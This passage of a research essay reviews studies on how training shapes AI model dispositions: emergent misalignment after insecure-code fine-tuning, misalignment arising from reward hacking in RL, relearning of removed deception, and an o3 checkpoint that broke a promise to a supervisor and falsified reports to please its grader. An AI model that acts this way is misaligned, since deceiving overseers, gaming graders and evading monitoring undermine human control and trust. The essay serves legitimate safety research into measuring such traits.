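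The team also found no significant amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without any preference. Reliable growth took both a preference and inherited weights, which suggests that selection has to accumulate to produce a lasting trend. This is the study's most worrying result for a company that keeps updating one model on user feedback. Restarting from an earlier model between rounds would be an effective defence, but would also discard useful improvements.

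Roe and colleagues used small datasets, single-turn prompts and two families of models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the results hold for frontier training. They tested each trait with only 12 questions and say they would have liked more questions and a stronger judge. Extreme scores can also mislead. One superstitious model scored close to the maximum when its answers had become almost nothing but lucky emojis. A developer would never release such a model, so some of the amplified cases provide little evidence about traits that could survive into a product.

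### Does emergent misalignment recur?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated things. Several teams have since repeated the training, so it is one of the few dispositions replicated across seeds, model families and laboratories.

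Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, with a control copy of each fine-tuned on secure code. The control is needed because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour a little. GPT-4o scored 91.8% on their alignment test before fine-tuning, 90.4% after secure code and 77.0% after insecure code, so the original result held up.

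The open models were less consistent. With two seeds each, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds. Three others were on one seed only:

| Model | Gap with one seed | Gap with the other |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |

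(The gap is how much lower the insecure-code model scored on a 10-point alignment scale.)

Counting significant results probably understates how well the effect recurs. All five of these models moved towards misalignment on both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on the first (p = 0.051). Across all 12 models, the insecure-code run scored worse in 19 of 23 pairs (sign test, p = 0.003). But two seeds of one model aren't fully independent evidence about models in general. If each model counts once, nine moved towards misalignment, two moved away and one averaged zero (p = 0.07). Insecure-code training may well push most models slightly towards misalignment, but the effect is large in only a few.

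Larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. That result depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the correlation may reflect differences between model families rather than size. They found a stronger correlation, 0.90, after training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models in that experiment significantly more misaligned. But reckless medical advice is closer to what the test measures, so that result is partly a direct effect of the training.

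#### Another laboratory

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during its reinforcement learning also became misaligned elsewhere. Outsiders can't rerun that training, but *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes a reproduction with open models at the UK AI Security Institute.

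In the version closest to a controlled experiment, the researchers trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat. After some instruction tuning, they trained each model with reinforcement learning, using two seeds, on programming problems where the cheats worked. A baseline had the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, which removed the selection for cheating.

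Both Olmo models learned to cheat on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did. Misalignment followed less reliably. The larger Olmo model's average misalignment rates were 6.3% and 5.7%, significantly higher than its baseline. The smaller model's increase was less clear because its baseline had also moved slightly towards misalignment, although its rates of 12.8% and 10.0% would have made it look like the stronger case without that baseline.

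Seeds with similar averages also behaved quite differently on individual tests. On a test called Frame Colleague, the smaller Olmo model's two seeds gave misaligned answers 65% and 39% of the time. On a test about disrupting monitoring, they did so 4% and 10% of the time. Which seed looked more misaligned therefore depended on the test.

The team accidentally ran another version in which the prompts also contained hints about the cheats. All four models then learned to cheat, and misalignment rose significantly in three of them but fell in GPT-OSS-120B.

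Golechha and colleagues also changed the judge, because the original one sometimes marked gibberish or confusion in open models as misalignment. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. They couldn't afford to train models above 120 billion parameters, and Anthropic's unpublished training may differ from theirs in ways that matter.

These replications test whether a result holds for other models, not whether a trait has consolidated in one recipe. If cheating makes Anthropic's models misaligned every time but rarely affects Olmo, the trait could still have consolidated in Anthropic's models. Only repeated runs of Anthropic's own recipe would show whether it had.

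### Cost, and what smaller controls can support

Four arms with ten replicates each require 40 training runs. No company is likely to repeat a frontier model's entire training 40 times, but 40 fine-tuning runs can be affordable. Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs took 43 training steps on 5,400 examples and used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Zeng and colleagues' full comparison crossed five selection rules with four amounts of data and three seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

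One option that takes less compute is to start every arm from a checkpoint of the real model, saved just before the suspected reward was introduced. This shows whether the reward changes the trait in that model, at the right scale. But all the arms share any chance effects from earlier training, as the hopelessness replicates did.

A developer can also run the whole experiment on a smaller model. If the trait rises in the original arm but not in the arm with the selection removed, the reward can cause the trait, though the size of the effect may differ in the large model. A null result is much weaker evidence. Insecure code had almost no effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the large effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

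Shortening the runs carries a similar risk. In the runs where emergent misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40. If the developer had stopped there to save money, both arms would have looked safe.

With only 12 runs, a developer could train six pairs of original and removed runs, but a sign test would reach significance only if the trait were higher in the original run of all six pairs (p = 0.03). If the reward adds 6 points to the trait and the between-run spread is 4 points, that will happen only about 38% of the time. Pairing the original runs with reversed ones raises this to about 89%, provided that reversing the reward lowers the trait by another 6 points. That result would show that the reward moves the trait, but the developer would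 still need the removed runs to find out how much of the original rise the reward caused.

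## Testing whether the trait is deeper and harder to remove

Two models can show a trait at almost the same rate even though one would lose it far more easily. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two open reasoning models to stop affirming users' false claims when instructed to please the user. The plain version taught a model to answer under pressure as it would without that pressure. A hardened version also simulated an attack by briefly pushing the model back towards deception and correcting it from there.

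QwQ-32B initially affirmed false claims on about 72% of test questions. The plain version of the training cut this to 1.0%, and the hardened version cut it to 3.5%. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers then raised the rate to 65.2% after the plain version, but only to 4.0% after the hardened one. The other model showed a similar gap, with 82.5% after the plain version and 10.7% after the hardened one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference even though each training was run only once. An ordinary honesty test, without the added fine-tuning, would have slightly favored the plain version.

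A score can also rise while the underlying disposition stays the same. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines the patterns of internal activity that go with particular traits in an open model, OLMo-3. Patterns taken from early in pretraining could still bring out the same traits in the finished model, which suggests that post-training mostly turns existing dispositions up or down. A rise from 12% to 18% may only mean that post-training turned up a disposition the model already had.

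Four marks suggest that training has strengthened the disposition itself:

- The trait appears in contexts where training never rewarded it.
- Replicates agree more closely on how often they show it.
- The trait persists after the reward stops.
- Removing the trait takes more counter-training, which is training on examples that don't show it.

Drift alone can produce the same result on every one of these tests. Researchers should therefore also test models that score just as high by chance, although nothing favoured the trait. Ten replicates of the older recipe will often include such a model. If they average 12% with a between-run spread of 4 points, the highest will typically score about 18%. Researchers should score that model again on fresh prompts, in case sampling error put it at the top. A proper comparison requires several such models.

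### Spreading to contexts without the reward

To test for spread, researchers list the kinds of prompt on which the suspected reward acted, then write test prompts of other kinds and use them to compare the original arm with the arm trained without that reward. OpenAI's creature words would count as spread because they also became more common outside the personality whose reward favoured them.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make traits spread on purpose. The researchers generated conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields from medicine to music. They used these conversations for 5% of one model's reinforcement learning and rewarded it for showing the traits. A baseline model received only ordinary training, with the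 same amount of computing power.

The team then gave both models 53 tests of alignment, safety and health, mostly built by other people for other purposes. The trained model did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. A model rewarded for good behaviour only in health conversations still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 and the baseline scored 0.136.

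Two checks support the view that the reward caused the improvement. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model trained with the original reward refused more often than the baseline (23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team excluded every question that either model had refused.

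However, the error bars cover only variation across test samples, and the paper reports no replicate training runs. If the 53 tests were independent and each equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 44 to 9 would occur about once in a million times. But a single lucky run can do well on many tests at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 between alignment tests across 13 OpenAI models. If replicates of one recipe correlated that strongly, chance would produce such a split about once in 40 times.

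The different versions of the experiment are more reassuring. All three models trained with the beneficial reward beat the baseline, including one whose conversations left out health and science, while the model trained with the general reward did not. Five runs would sort this neatly by chance about one time in ten, and the five were not all given the same tests. The reward probably caused the spread, but a repeat could easily give a figure several points above or below 9.1.

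A trait can spread to other behaviors for reasons other than depth. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. After training on the documents alone, the models rarely or never showed either habit. But when the team then fine-tuned them to show one habit, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced the other habit.

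A trait may therefore appear in an unrewarded context because something the model read earlier linked it to the rewarded behaviour. Researchers can check this by rewarding a different behaviour of the same kind. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the models on alternatives that the documents didn't mention, the linked habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports that most character-trained models take on the intended values but also change in unintended ways, so broad change by itself is a poor measure of depth.

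### Closer agreement between replicates

If training pushes every run towards the same level of a trait, chance should affect each run's result less. The test compares the spread between runs in the original arm with the spread in the random-choice arm. It needs many replicates. With ten per arm, one spread has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and with five per arm, about three times.

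Drift can produce close agreement between replicates when their scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, a spread of 0.38 in log-odds is 4 percentage points for a trait at 12%, 9.5 points at 50%, and only 1.1 points at 97%. The replicates at 97% would look almost identical, even though luck affects them just as much. Researchers should therefore compare spreads in log-odds and shouldn't read much into agreement at the extremes. Replicates that share an early model may also agree only because they inherited the same chance result from it.

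This is probably the weakest of the four marks. Close agreement supports consolidation, but wide disagreement is not good evidence against it, because selection can also widen the spread. Reinforcement learning widened it for political answers in two of three small models, and the July judging loops drove the same trait up in some runs and down in others.

### Persisting after the reward stops

The researchers take the finished model, remove the reward suspected of producing the trait, continue the rest of the training, and test for the trait at intervals. They do the same with the models that acquired the trait by chance.

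Without that comparison the test shows very little, because a random walk has no tendency to return to its starting point. If further training adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that reached 18% by luck will still be above 15% about 93% of the time. Retraining from scratch without the reward also shows very little, because the score should return to about 12% whether selection or luck had raised it.

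Traits can persist for a long time without being renewed. Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded over repeated cycles of fine-tuning. In the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, all three lineages still mentioned owls at the end, while the original model never did in 300 answers. An internal measure of fondness for owls fell more slowly than the behaviour and was still at 56% to 58% after ten generations. Most of the behavioural loss came in the first generation, so a test that stops early would overestimate how fast a trait fades.

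If a trait survives ordinary training, that is also weak evidence that it would survive counter-training. After Tang and Khanna removed deception with the plain method, another 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions left the deception rate at 2.2% in one model and 5.8% in the other, but ten steps on deceptive answers undid the removal.

### Resisting counter-training

To measure how hard the trait is to remove, researchers train each model on the same examples that don't show the trait, in the same order and with the same settings, and count the steps until the trait score falls to a fixed level.

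A model that starts with a higher score needs more steps to reach a given low score because its score has further to fall. Suppose each step lowers the log-odds by 0.1. A model at 18% then takes about five steps to reach 12%, while one at 30% takes about 11, even though the trait weakens at the same rate in both. The researchers should either match the starting scores, which is possible with the lucky models, or compare how much the log-odds fall per step.

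A model can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses what produced it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with a known grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Across four seeds, the models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing. But they could still interpret text that used those rules, and their internal representations of the rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps.

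The time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to erode the representations was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. A steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas accumulated noise moves them a distance proportional only to the square root of that number. In principle, developers could also use this difference to help tell selection from drift in a trait, by training several replicates at each of two learning rates and comparing how many steps a typical change takes.

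Because part of the trait can remain hidden after removal, a good test should also train the trait back in and compare the model with one that never had it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* makes this comparison for a chess skill, protecting the king. Models that had unlearned the skill reached a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps of further training, even though that training left out positions in which the king was in check. The competence of models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 0.03.

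Dispositions also return quickly. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that several methods seemed to remove a model's tendency to give harmful answers about animal abuse, but that one pass through a set of relearning examples almost fully restored it. As a control, Tang and Khanna tried their ten deceptive examples on the untreated models, which began to affirm false claims on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not done so before. The treated models relapsed at a much higher rate, but the untreated models' answers may have been harder to corrupt because the control used only questions on which those models had already resisted.

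Prompts can also test a trait's resistance, and they take less compute. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes telling models to break character and checking whether a classifier can still recognise the trained persona in their answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly opened each conversation with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score across five health tests fell by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by 0.119, from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models gained about equally from instructions to be a careful adviser, so the trained model had not become harder to steer in general.

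Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the beneficial-traits model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. But unlike the baseline in the other experiments, the comparison model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. As they point out, the extra resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general. Fine-tuning the ordinary baseline in the same way would be an easy test of this.

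### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A different approach is to find out what the behaviour depends on. In July 2026 a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, applied this approach to reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the model believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores answers. Ordinary tests can't reveal this tendency, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

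Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of a checkpoint.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. They fine-tuned the other copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
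4. They gave both copies the same task and measured the gap in their behaviour.

The documents need to describe both parties' preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may then think it is being tested.

The team applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

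| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, but that rate alone couldn't show why. The 9% shows that much of the behaviour depended on what the model believed the grader wanted. This dependence was far weaker in the early checkpoint. A second task, about falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

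The team also tested neutral coding habits, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in all six possible pairs, which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew in all three pairs that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairs stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The pairs without the grader serve as reference traits, and they make it unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to documents in general.

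The control gaps weren't perfectly stable. Højmark and colleagues calculate the probability that each gap grew between the early and late checkpoints. It is 1.000 for every pairing with the grader, and 0.623, 0.980 and 0.835 for the others. The 0.980 is for users against EU law, a gap that RL had no obvious reason to change. The growth also varied between tests. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.171.

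Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. When the team kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the overall growth remained, but on the ten newer tests this filter discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers. The method seems fairly sound, because it usually identified the right party in models that the team had trained to please a particular, known party. However, a model trained to please users often still favoured the grader.

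#### One run, four checkpoints

The promise gap widened by 62 points, far more than sampling error or noise from the document fine-tuning can explain. Each percentage is based on about 300 answers, which gives the 62-point change a sampling error of about 4.5 points. When the team repeated one fine-tuning setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so independent sets would probably vary more.

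Neither of them measures how much the gap would vary if OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning. All four checkpoints come from one run, which the team lists as a limitation. If the gap followed a random walk during training, it would still rise at all three steps between checkpoints one time in eight. The three grader pairings also don't independently confirm the result, because they test the same checkpoints against the same grader.

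Evidence from other models makes pure drift less likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models with rewards that the models could earn by tampering with tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Reinforcement learning therefore increased reward-seeking in all three models, including o3. This fits a common cause, though the size of the effect varied widely. It is reasonable to conclude that this o3 run produced a more reward-seeking model, and plausible that the recipe tends to do so.

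For the trend to count as evidence about the recipe, OpenAI would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with new seeds and measure how much the gap widens in each run. If it widened by 62 points on average with a standard deviation of 30, three runs would give a p-value of 0.07 and five would give 0.01. Another set of runs with shuffled rewards would show how much of the widening comes from long training alone. The promise test needs only four document fine-tunings per run, so nearly all the compute would go to the reinforcement learning.
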